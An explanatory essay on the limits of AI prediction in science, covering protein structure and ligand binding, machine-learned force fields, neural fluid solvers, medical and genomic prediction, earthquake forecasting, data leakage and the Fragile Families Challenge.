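A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody can predict where any one of them will be after a few collisions. Yet the pressure follows from a formula that schoolchildren learn:

$$P = \frac{NkT}{V}$$

Here N is the number of molecules, T the temperature, V the volume and k a constant. The formula works because pressure is an average over many small pushes. In a millisecond, about 3 × 10²⁰ molecules hit each square centimetre of the container's wall. When independent pushes add up, their random variation relative to the total shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pushes, so the pressure over that millisecond varies by only about one part in 15 billion. Almost every arrangement of the molecules gives the same pressure, so we can predict the pressure without knowing the actual arrangement.

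Stable structures are instead predictable because errors shrink with time. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so two marbles that start slightly apart end up closer together, and the Lyapunov exponent λ is negative. Calculating a structure's energy is simpler still, because it depends only on the atoms' current positions and requires no forecast.

The answers can still be hard to get. A bowl with thousands of dips has thousands of possible resting places, and finding the lowest may take too much computation.

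### The shapes of single proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins must fold into a particular shape to work. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, too many for any program to try. Programs can use evidence from evolution to narrow them down.

Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch in a folded protein. A mutation that makes the 12th bulkier may do less harm if another makes the 80th smaller. Over millions of years, such paired changes accumulate in the versions of the protein that different species carry. A program can line up thousands of related sequences, look for positions that tend to change together, and infer that they are close in space. With enough such pairs, it can work out the protein's shape, much as you could draw a map from a table of distances between towns.

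AlphaFold 2, a neural network that Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, combined this evolutionary record with patterns learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Its first big test was CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains, laboratories give the organisers details of structures they have measured but not yet published, and competitors get only the sequences. This makes data leakage much less of a worry than in most tests of AI.

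*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 2024 round of CASP. One CASP score measures how closely the predicted chain follows the measured one, on a scale from 0 to 100. AlphaFold 2 raised the median for the best predictions above 90 in 2020. The median has hardly moved since, even though AlphaFold 3 came out in 2024, and the reviewers think this is because the measurements are themselves slightly uncertain. For most single proteins, the test could therefore detect almost no further improvement. The remaining failures are mainly large proteins. Of the 21 cases in which even the best prediction scored below 90, only three involved proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

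For much of CASP's history, groups that used human judgement beat fully automatic servers, but in 2024 an automatic server had the best results for single proteins. The predictions also helped an assessor suggest corrections to three of the experimental structures.

Predicting protein structures is now routine, and Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted structures. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal AI model took under four weeks that year to rewrite the code of more than 30 open-source models for predicting and designing biological molecules, making them about four times faster on average.

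### Complexes, motion and binding

Most proteins work by attaching to something or changing shape, and predictions of both are less reliable. For the 40 protein complexes in CASP's 2024 round, the best predictions scored about 0.8 out of 1 on the accuracy of the contacts between the parts. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think structures determined by experiment would score higher. Antibodies attached to their targets were especially hard to predict. The two proteins didn't evolve together, so there are no paired mutations to show where they touch.

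Predicting how molecules change shape was even harder. Of ten targets with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one prediction accurately captured a previously unknown shape. For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, nearly all predictions were poor unless someone had already measured a similar structure. The most likely reason is a shortage of examples, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

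Drug designers mostly want to know where a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, attaches to a protein and how tightly. AlphaFold 3's median error on the 2024 ligands was just over one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom), so about half its predictions were good enough for a chemist choosing what to make next. Predictions of binding strength were poor. The best had a rank correlation of 0.42, so it would put two randomly chosen compounds in the right order about 71% of the time. Giving competitors the measured structures didn't improve these predictions.

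These models may also rely on familiar patterns instead of chemistry. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one version, they replaced all the amino acids that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the protein's attraction to ATP. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the binding pocket. Four leading models still put ATP in or near its original position, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

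The researchers then repeated this with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among its confident predictions, 78% were correct for the natural proteins. After the changes, 42–52% still had the ligand in its original place. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so a few of those predictions might be right, but a ligand can hardly fit in a pocket that is already full. The models did respond when Masters and colleagues added chemical groups to a sugar so that it no longer fitted its pocket. One model moved the sugar out at once, and AlphaFold 3 moved it gradually.

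Two later tests seem to disagree about how much co-folding models depend on similarity to their training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell steadily as the complexes became less like those in the training data, and a newer model with almost two more years of data did no better on unfamiliar cases. But *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on 489 unpublished complexes of one coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the ligands to within two ångströms, compared with 40% for a conventional docking program, which tries many positions in a rigid protein and scores each with a physics-based formula. AlphaFold 3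 did about equally well on ligands chemically unlike any in its training data.

The two results are probably compatible. Škrinjar and colleagues measured whether a similar ligand had sat in a similar position in a similar pocket, while Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands' chemistry. The coronavirus ligands all bind in the same pocket, many through the same few contacts, and up to 326 earlier examples were public before the models' training ended. So the models can predict how a new molecule binds if it binds in a familiar way. But in 20 of the complexes, a loop of the protein makes a less familiar movement, swinging open by about eight ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 didn't predict this in any of them.

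Later systems do better on unfamiliar cases. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar complexes in Škrinjar and colleagues' collection. The company also reported that the system produced 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions of antibodies attached to their targets, estimated binding strength better than the best physics-based methods, and in some examples correctly predicted pockets that open only when a ligand binds. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Xinhua news agency that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes, at the latest CASP in November 2026. The team ran several prediction programs and chose among their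 answers. Its ranking doesn't show how close it came to experimental accuracy.

Designing a new protein is a stricter test than predicting an existing one, because a laboratory can make the new protein and see whether it works. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude models designed proteins to bind 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Of the individual designs, 22% to 35% worked. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, objected that Claude had followed a detailed prompt of about 30,000 tokens and run specialist models that protein designers already use, and had not learned protein physics.

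In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 designed protein shapes using only reasoning and ordinary code. Specialist models then chose the amino acids and which designs to test. According to ifeng's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets, compared with 19% in the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialist model. A newer internal OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark, 43.7% to 27.8%. General-purpose models still seem to depend heavily on the evolutionary record. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search protein databases and much worse when they couldn't.

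### Atoms and materials

The quantum mechanics of their electrons determines how atoms behave, but the time needed to solve the equations exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Most researchers use an approximation called density functional theory (DFT), which works with the overall density of electrons at each point in space. The time DFT takes grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so a system with ten times as many atoms takes about a thousand times longer.

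Calculating the forces between atoms is too slow for simulating their motion if each calculation takes an hour. The simulation must recalculate the forces about every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ s), so one nanosecond takes a million steps. At an hour per step, that would take 114 years.

A learned force field replaces most of this work. Researchers first run DFT on many small arrangements of atoms and record the energies and forces. They then train a neural network to look at an atom's neighbours and estimate that atom's share of the energy, $\varepsilon_i$. Adding up the shares gives the total energy, and the force on each atom is the direction and rate at which that total falls as the atom moves:

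$$E = \sum_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

A machine-learned force field calculates the force on each atom from its neighbours alone, so doubling the number of atoms only doubles the computation. *UMA* (2025) introduced a family of these force fields and reports that they can cut a calculation from hours to less than a second. At one second per step, simulating a nanosecond in a million steps takes under 12 days.

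Atoms move chaotically, so their simulated paths soon diverge from those in any real sample. This rarely matters, because researchers use these simulations to find averages, such as a liquid's density or how fast ions move through a battery.

Older force fields used simple, hand-designed formulas. They were fast but much less accurate, and usually covered only a few materials. That trade-off has weakened. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) presents a family of models that covers a broad range of chemistry. The smallest runs 1.8 to 2.5 times faster than a hand-designed formula on carbon and copper, and the largest is nearly as accurate as a leading set of learned force fields at about a hundred times their speed. The researchers simulated 2.048 billion atoms on 1,024 graphics chips, though that many copper atoms would form a cube only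 0.3 micrometres wide. *ILMlip* (2026) describes another fast model, which isn't the most accurate available but ran a 10,000-atom simulation 920 times faster than an established model.

A force field trained on DFT also reproduces DFT's errors. Most of these come from one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for how electrons avoid one another. An exact version exists in theory, but nobody knows its formula, so physicists have spent decades designing approximations. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) introduced Skala, a neural network that learns this term from much more precise quantum calculations. Skala was more accurate than leading hybrid functionals, the usual choice when accuracy matters, across a broad range of molecules made of main-group elements such as carbon and oxygen. It kept improving as its developers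 added data, without becoming slower to run. In August 2026, *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* described adding Skala to CP2K, a widely used simulation program.

This field has an advantage over RNA research because its training data come from known equations. Anyone with enough computing power can make more without waiting for laboratory experiments.

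Even an accurately calculated energy doesn't show whether a material can exist in reality. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 compounds calculated to be stable. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. They argued that about two-thirds were probably known materials in which two elements share the same positions at random. The calculations had placed each element in its own positions, so ordered versions of known materials were mistaken for new compounds. The Berkeley team accepted that a human could analyse the X-ray data better but defended the project as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do.

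### Fluids and plasmas

Conventional fluid solvers work on a grid, as physics-based weather models do. Researchers can train a network on a solver's output to replace the solver. Many have reported large speed-ups, but McGreivy and Hakim found that most articles claiming such speed-ups compared the network with weak baselines.

They describe two common mistakes. The first is to compare a rough network with a very precise solver. Any solver runs faster on a coarser grid, so by this method one could "prove" that a solver is far faster than itself. A fair test compares speed at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed. The second mistake is to choose an inefficient solver when much better ones exist. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, which won seven of them. These four give an idea of the range:

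| Published result for the network | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 40–80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Up to 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

Failures also seem to go unpublished. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 95% reported only positive results, and none reported only negative ones.

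The review covered articles up to April 2023 and left out weather, where AI's gains have held up against strong competing methods. One difference is that AI weather models learn partly from real observations, while a network trained only on a solver's output has no observations to correct the solver's errors. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) reports that such networks can still sometimes be more accurate than the solver they learned from. Their main advantage, though, is usually speed.

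Newer tests mostly support the criticism. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) compared a dozen networks with a conventional solver on coarse grids. After 80 steps, the best network had an error of 0.32, compared with 0.01 for the solver on a 64-by-64 grid. Chaos can't explain the gap, because the coarse solver was still accurate. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) retrained a published network and got errors 2 to 40 times larger than the original study reported on every nontrivial case.

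Training costs matter too. A network pays for itself only after it has replaced enough solver runs:

$$N^* = \frac{\text{cost of training data} + \text{cost of training}}{\text{cost of a solver run} - \text{cost of a network run}}$$

Suppose the training data take 1,000 one-hour solver runs, training takes another 200 hours, and the network then needs one minute per problem. The network breaks even with the solver on total time after about 1,220 problems. It would save an engineer a lot of time in testing a million wing shapes, but the solver would be the better choice for a single wing. For the retrained network, the break-even point was about 16 million problems even on the most generous count, and on a full count it never broke even.

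Fusion research is a more promising use. In a fusion reactor, turbulence carries heat out of the plasma, and designers need to know how fast. A full description of the particles needs six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity. But charged particles circle rapidly around magnetic field lines, and averaging over that circling removes one dimension. With 100 grid points per dimension, this cuts the grid from 10¹² points to 10¹⁰. According to *GKFieldFlow* (2026), such simulations are still too slow for most routine work, let alone for controlling a plasma in real time.

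Paischer, Galletti and colleagues (2025), in *GyroSwin*, trained a network on the full five-dimensional simulations of plasma turbulence. Conventional shortcuts exist here too, but they leave out effects that arise only in five dimensions. The network captured some of these effects and estimated the flow of heat accurately. Designers care about the average flow, so the network doesn't have to place every eddy correctly. *A Pre-trained Variational Autoencoder for Gyrokinetic Plasma Turbulence Surrogate Modeling* (2026) therefore checked its network against the statistics of the turbulence.

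### When a simulation can replace an experiment

Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that CASP once assessed whether predictions were useful at all, and now mostly assesses how close they are to making experiments unnecessary. For many single proteins, a biologist who needs only the overall shape can already use a prediction instead of a measurement. The same is true of many properties of simple materials. For both, the relevant rules or patterns are well known, the answer is stable, and researchers have checked the method on thousands of similar cases.

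Simulations are often more useful for choosing experiments than for replacing them. If 22% of designed proteins work and the failures are independent, testing ten gives a 92% chance of at least one success, though laboratory tests are still needed to identify which ones work. Failures on the same target usually share causes, so the real chance is lower, but it is still far higher than when testing molecules at random.

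Simulations are much further from predicting how whole cells behave. The physics of a cell's atoms is known, but nobody can simulate that many atoms for long enough, so a model has to describe the cell in terms of genes, proteins and reactions, which requires knowing what those parts do. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, close to the fewest it could live on, and they didn't know what 149 of them were for. A model can't include a mechanism that nobody has discovered, unless it learns the mechanism's effects from experiments on living cells. Researchers also haven't measured most of the reaction rates and protein quantities in a human cell, and these differ between cells.

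Predicting a drug's effect on a patient adds further steps. The body has to absorb the drug without breaking it down too soon, enough of it has to reach the right tissue, it has to bind its target, it must not do serious harm elsewhere, and the target has to play a meaningful role in the disease. If a simulation predicted each of these five steps correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 59% of the time. AI has made the most progress on binding, the step with the best data.

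OpenBind, a British project, aims to supply some of the missing data by measuring 500,000 protein–ligand complexes in five years. A model trained on these data should predict binding better. Data on patients accumulate more slowly because, however well an AI chose a drug, it takes at least five years to observe whether the drug prevents heart attacks over five years.

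## What can AI detect in large datasets that experts miss?

Hospitals, gene archives and earthquake monitoring networks hold far more records than any specialist could read, and some of the useful information in them is too faint for a person to notice. AI models have used this information to beat experts in a few cases. More often they have only matched or beaten older software, and some published successes came from mistakes in testing.

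### How weak signals add up

Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease, and each of many small clues in their records points to the right answer 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If the clues are independent, the majority of nine clues is right 62% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right 84%, because the clues' random errors partly cancel out.

A neural network can weigh all 101 clues at once, which few doctors could do. The best possible expected Brier score is about 0.23 with nine clues and 0.11 with 101, so the network's irreducible error is less than half that of a doctor who weighs only nine clues from the same file.

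Real clues overlap, which reduces this advantage. If each pair of clues has a correlation of ρ, then n clues are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 clues are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten. A new kind of measurement can therefore help more than a large amount of the same kind.

The network also has to learn from past cases whether each clue makes an outcome more or less likely, and with too few cases it will learn coincidences. If researchers check 1,000 useless clues on 100 patients, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance.

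### Retinal photographs and health records

Doctors photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict things nobody had thought these images could reveal. The table shows their results on about 12,000 other people. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

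| Prediction | Network's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 (guessing) |
| Age | Off by 3.3 years | 7.1 years (always giving the average) |
| Systolic blood pressure | Off by 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg (average) |
| Body mass index | Off by 3.3 | 3.6 (average) |
| Major heart or circulatory event within five years | AUC 0.70 | 0.72 (SCORE, a standard risk calculator) |

The result for sex shows that the photographs contained information specialists had overlooked, though doctors can learn a patient's sex without a photograph. For heart risk, the network did no better than a risk calculator, but the test included only 150 cardiac events, too few to tell which predicts better. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66, so the network may have predicted risk largely by estimating the patient's age.

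*Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022) reports that a later system, ORAiCLE, was up to 12% more accurate at predicting cardiovascular disease over five years than an established score based on the Framingham equations, which estimate heart risk from measurements such as cholesterol. ORAiCLE needed only the photograph and the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, so it could be useful where patients haven't had blood tests. The researchers didn't compare it with doctors.

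Health records contain a different kind of hidden information, in the order and timing of a person's illnesses. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to medical histories by treating each diagnosis as a word with an age attached. The resulting model, Delphi-2M, calculates a person's current rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death. To simulate a possible future, a program draws the next event and its date from these rates, adds it to the history and repeats the process.

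The researchers trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. On other participants, its average AUC was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years later. Some of the short-range accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because doctors investigating one illness often make several related diagnoses within weeks.

Delphi-2M did about as well as the risk scores that doctors use for heart disease and dementia, and better than those for death. For diabetes it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, because medical histories didn't make up for the missing measurement. Its simulations of future diagnoses were only modestly more accurate than simulations based on age and sex alone, which got 12–13% right. Delphi-2M got 17% right in the first year and fewer than 14% after 20 years.

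So Delphi-2M's main advantage is its range. A doctor could use one model instead of hundreds of separate scores, many of which don't exist yet. Whether it predicts better than a doctor who knows the patient is still unknown.

### The effects of mutations

About 71 million possible mutations would swap one amino acid for another in a human protein, and by 2023 specialists had classified roughly 0.1% of them as harmful or harmless. That year, Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense classified 89%. It relies partly on the same evolutionary record as AlphaFold. If fish, mice and people all have the same amino acid at some position, natural selection has probably removed changes there because they were harmful.

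DeepMind set AlphaMissense's thresholds so that about 90% of its labels would be right for mutations that specialists had already classified. Its warnings about a particular patient could be right much less often, because a person carries roughly 9,000 mutations of the kind AlphaMissense labels, and nearly all are harmless. If a program wrongly flagged just 5% of them, the doctor would have about 450 false alarms to investigate.

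Most mutations fall outside the parts of DNA that encode proteins, where they may switch genes on or off. In 2025, DeepMind introduced AlphaGenome, which reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how a mutation would affect the activity of nearby genes. It matched or beat the best earlier programs in nearly all of 26 tests of mutation effects. It still had trouble with genetic switches more than 100,000 letters away from the gene they control, and DeepMind didn't design it to predict a person's health from their whole genome.

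AlphaGenome estimates the activity of a gene from a million letters of DNA, which no person can do. The alternative is a laboratory experiment, and geneticists can use the program to decide which of thousands of mutations to test first.

### Telling real findings from altered ones

Language models have beaten experts directly on BrainBench, a test of neuroscience findings. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) paired each of 200 summaries of articles published in 2023 with a version in which the main result was changed. For example, a drug that increased some brain activity might now reduce it. Experts and models had to pick the real version. The researchers measured how predictable each version's text was to a model, based on its training, and counted the more predictable one as the model's choice.

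The models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, while guessing would give 50%. Neuroscientists in the top 20% for self-rated expertise on a question averaged 66.2%. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap, because the models did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have been in their training data as drafts. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods.

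That finding may also reflect how summaries are written. Scientists write them after they know the result, and their description of the background may hint at it. Someone forecasting a real experiment would have only the plan. The neuroscientists saw the same hints, but a model that has read millions of summaries may be much better at picking them up. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. This shows that models don't need to read as people do, but it's unclear how much they learned about brains and how much about the way neuroscientists write.

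A stricter test would use predictions made before anyone ran the experiments. Scientists might do best by working with the models, because different questions were hard for people and for models. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between people and models, compared with 0.75 between pairs of models.

### Many more small earthquakes, but no warning of large ones

Machine learning has been very good at finding small earthquakes. Seismometers also record traffic, wind and waves, so an analyst can easily miss a faint tremor. In 2021, Yen Joe Tan and colleagues used a neural network to find about 900,000 earthquakes in one year of recordings from central Italy, roughly ten times as many as the local monitoring agency had listed.

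Such detailed records haven't yet helped seismologists predict large earthquakes, as many hoped they would. According to the US Geological Survey, no scientist has ever predicted the date, place and magnitude of a major earthquake.

What seismologists can forecast is how the chance of an earthquake changes from day to day. The standard method is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, which treats earthquakes a little like infections:

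$$\text{rate of earthquakes} = \mu + \sum_i g(t_i, r_i, m_i)$$

Here μ is a constant background rate, and each past earthquake i adds an amount g. This amount shrinks with the time $t_i$ since that earthquake and the distance $r_i$ from it, and grows exponentially with its magnitude $m_i$.

*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) tested five neural networks on Californian earthquakes, and none outperformed ETAS overall, even though ETAS has well-known flaws that a neural network should be able to correct. For example, ETAS assumes that aftershocks spread equally in all directions, when they often follow a fault. The networks did relatively well in quiet periods and worst after large earthquakes, when forecasts matter most.

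This doesn't show that ETAS is near the limit. None of the networks used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and some used only the last 20 events. The networks' timing forecasts also improved relative to ETAS when the records included smaller earthquakes, so the extra detections seem to contain some useful information.

The most publicised claim of an AI breakthrough in this field concerned aftershocks. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues reported that a neural network with 13,451 adjustable parameters predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a traditional calculation of stress in the rock. In *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) got the same 0.85 from a formula with two parameters and a single measure of stress. They got 0.86 using the distance from the main rupture and how far the fault had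 slipped.

The network did beat the traditional calculation, as DeVries and colleagues said, and they noted that simple measures of stress explained most of its success. But some of the same researchers had already scored about 0.85 with those measures in 2017, so the network added no accuracy. None of the methods was precise, either. Only 5.4% of the places where the network or the two-parameter formula predicted aftershocks had any.

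*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) found a similar problem in Alim's earlier work on Central Asia. A neural network had seemed better than a simple linear model at forecasting weekly earthquake counts. Once the linear model included a separate average rate for each area, the network's advantage fell to 3.4%, and all of it came from one area in one week, out of 4,420 such cases. Without that week, the network was slightly worse.

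A newer approach is to look for warning signs in groups of related earthquakes. Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues, in *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization* (2026), described each group by about 100 features, such as how tightly its earthquakes clustered, and used a program to sort the groups without predefined categories. A distinct category appeared weeks to months before large earthquakes in Turkey, Italy and Chile, but not before two others, in Italy in 2016 and Japan in 2024.

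The researchers chose the three successful cases because earlier studies had already found unusual activity before them. To turn the method into a warning system, they would need to know how often the same pattern appears without a large earthquake following. Suppose a region's chance of a large earthquake is 1 in 10,000 in an average week, and a pattern raises it a hundredfold. That would be an important discovery, but the chance would still be only 1%, so 99 out of 100 alarms would be false. Karimpouli told GFZ, the German research centre where the method was developed, that the method does not allow deterministic prediction.

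Kyoto University's *Can AI help us predict earthquakes?* (2025) describes a machine-learning model that predicted laboratory earthquakes on a metre-scale artificial fault. Researchers can put sensors beside such a fault and make it slip repeatedly. A natural fault may produce a large earthquake once in several centuries, and the stress and friction that determine whether a small rupture keeps growing are kilometres underground. Data from a million small earthquakes are a poor substitute for measurements of that stress and friction, or for examples of large earthquakes.

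### Leakage and shortcuts

A model that searches for faint patterns will also find any that researchers put in the data by accident. This can happen through data leakage, when information about the answers reaches the model during training or testing. Stockman and colleagues found a clear case in a benchmark that Ricky Chen, Brandon Amos and Maximilian Nickel built in 2021 from Japanese earthquakes. The benchmark divided the earthquake record into month-long segments and alternated them between training and testing.

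Suppose a strong earthquake in late January causes aftershocks throughout February. If January is in the test set and February is in the training set, the model has already learned from the aftershocks of the earthquake it is supposed to forecast, which a real forecaster in January could not have done. The benchmark also left out the period around the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 as an outlier, although people would have most needed a forecast then.

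Leakage can be much harder to spot. A 2020 paper in *Nature* reported that traces of microbial DNA could distinguish many types of cancer. Critics later showed that a step meant to make the samples comparable had given each cancer type its own artificial signature, even for microbes absent from the raw data. The model had learned to recognize these signatures. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, the paper had been cited over 600 times before anyone found the error, and *Nature* retracted it in 2024.

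In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) compiled reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 329 papers affected by leakage and related errors. By May 2024, their list at Princeton University had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they cover only fields where someone looked for it and found it. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Every paper they checked that claimed a large advantage for complex machine learning had leakage, and without it the complex models did little better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

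Another kind of failure is a shortcut, a real pattern that has nothing to do with what researchers want to predict and so may disappear elsewhere. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other. The network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, perhaps from differences in the equipment or the markers technicians place on the image.

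Ranking these patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.86. The network reached 0.93 on new patients from the same two hospitals but only 0.82 at a third, where this shortcut no longer worked. It had learned something about pneumonia, but less than the score of 0.93 suggested.

### Confirming a real advantage

Testing a model at new sites catches many shortcuts. Shmatko and colleagues ran Delphi-2M on the records of 1.93 million Danes without changing any of its parameters, which rules out that it had only learned the quirks of UK Biobank. But testing at a new site won't catch a shortcut that also works there. If doctors in both countries order more tests for patients they already suspect are ill, a model could learn to predict the doctors' suspicions in both.

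Forecasting events that haven't happened yet is the best protection against leakage, because nobody knows the outcomes. Between 2007 and 2018, 27 models run by an international group of seismologists automatically issued more than 50,000 next-day forecasts for California. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* compared these with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above that followed. About two-thirds of the models were consistent with where the earthquakes happened, but only a quarter were consistent with how many there were. Newer models and those that had learned from smaller earthquakes did better.

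Alim used a less demanding version of the same idea, fixing the models with data up to 2023 and then testing them on earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026. The main finding, that common forecasting methods underestimate how often weeks with very many earthquakes occur, held up. Three other predictions that Alim had written down in advance were wrong, which readers would probably never have learned from an ordinary study of past data.

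In medicine, a randomised trial can also show whether a model's advantage holds when doctors use it with patients. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast X-rays read either by radiologists alone, usually two for each woman, or by radiologists with help from an AI system. The AI sorted the images by risk, so that most needed only one reader, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings.

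Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are more likely to be dangerous. In results published in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that AI did not make radiologists miss dangerous cancers while it reduced their work.

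## Why are individual lives hard to predict?

Medical records help predict some diseases, but it is much harder to predict whether a child will do well at school or a family will lose its home. Although researchers in the largest test so far had thousands of facts about each family, their predictions were only slightly better than a simple formula's. Records covering whole populations have helped somewhat, but asking someone is still one of the best ways to predict whether they will have a child.

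### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when each child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers, tested the children and visited their homes.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition held in 2017, before outside researchers could see the data from age 15. Competitors received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half the families they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), eviction, material hardship such as trouble paying bills, and whether the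 main caregiver had been laid off or had taken job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The organisers withheld some of the answers until the competition ended, so nobody could tune a model to them.

For comparison, an expert chose four predictors for a simple statistical model. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or a similar one, when the child was nine.

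The organisers scored the 160 teams with R², which measures how much better a set of predictions is than always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of the model's squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared errors from guessing the average}}$$

Suppose three children have grade averages of 2, 3 and 4. Guessing 3 for everyone gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, or 2 in total. A model that predicts 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 has squared errors of 0.81, 0 and 0.81, or 1.62 in total. Its R² is therefore 1 − 1.62/2 = 0.19, where perfect predictions would score 1.

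The best entry for grades scored 0.19, which means its typical error was only about 10% smaller than that of guessing the average (the square root of 1 − 0.19 is about 0.9). The best score for material hardship was about 0.2, and the best scores for the other four outcomes were about 0.05. The model with four predictors did slightly worse than the winners and better than many entries.

The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and averaging them hardly helped. This is fair evidence that the winners did about as well as anyone could with these data. But every team learned from the same 2,121 families, so having too few examples could have limited them all. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the results therefore don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable. The results do support the narrower claim that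 predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, particularly for young and marginalised groups.

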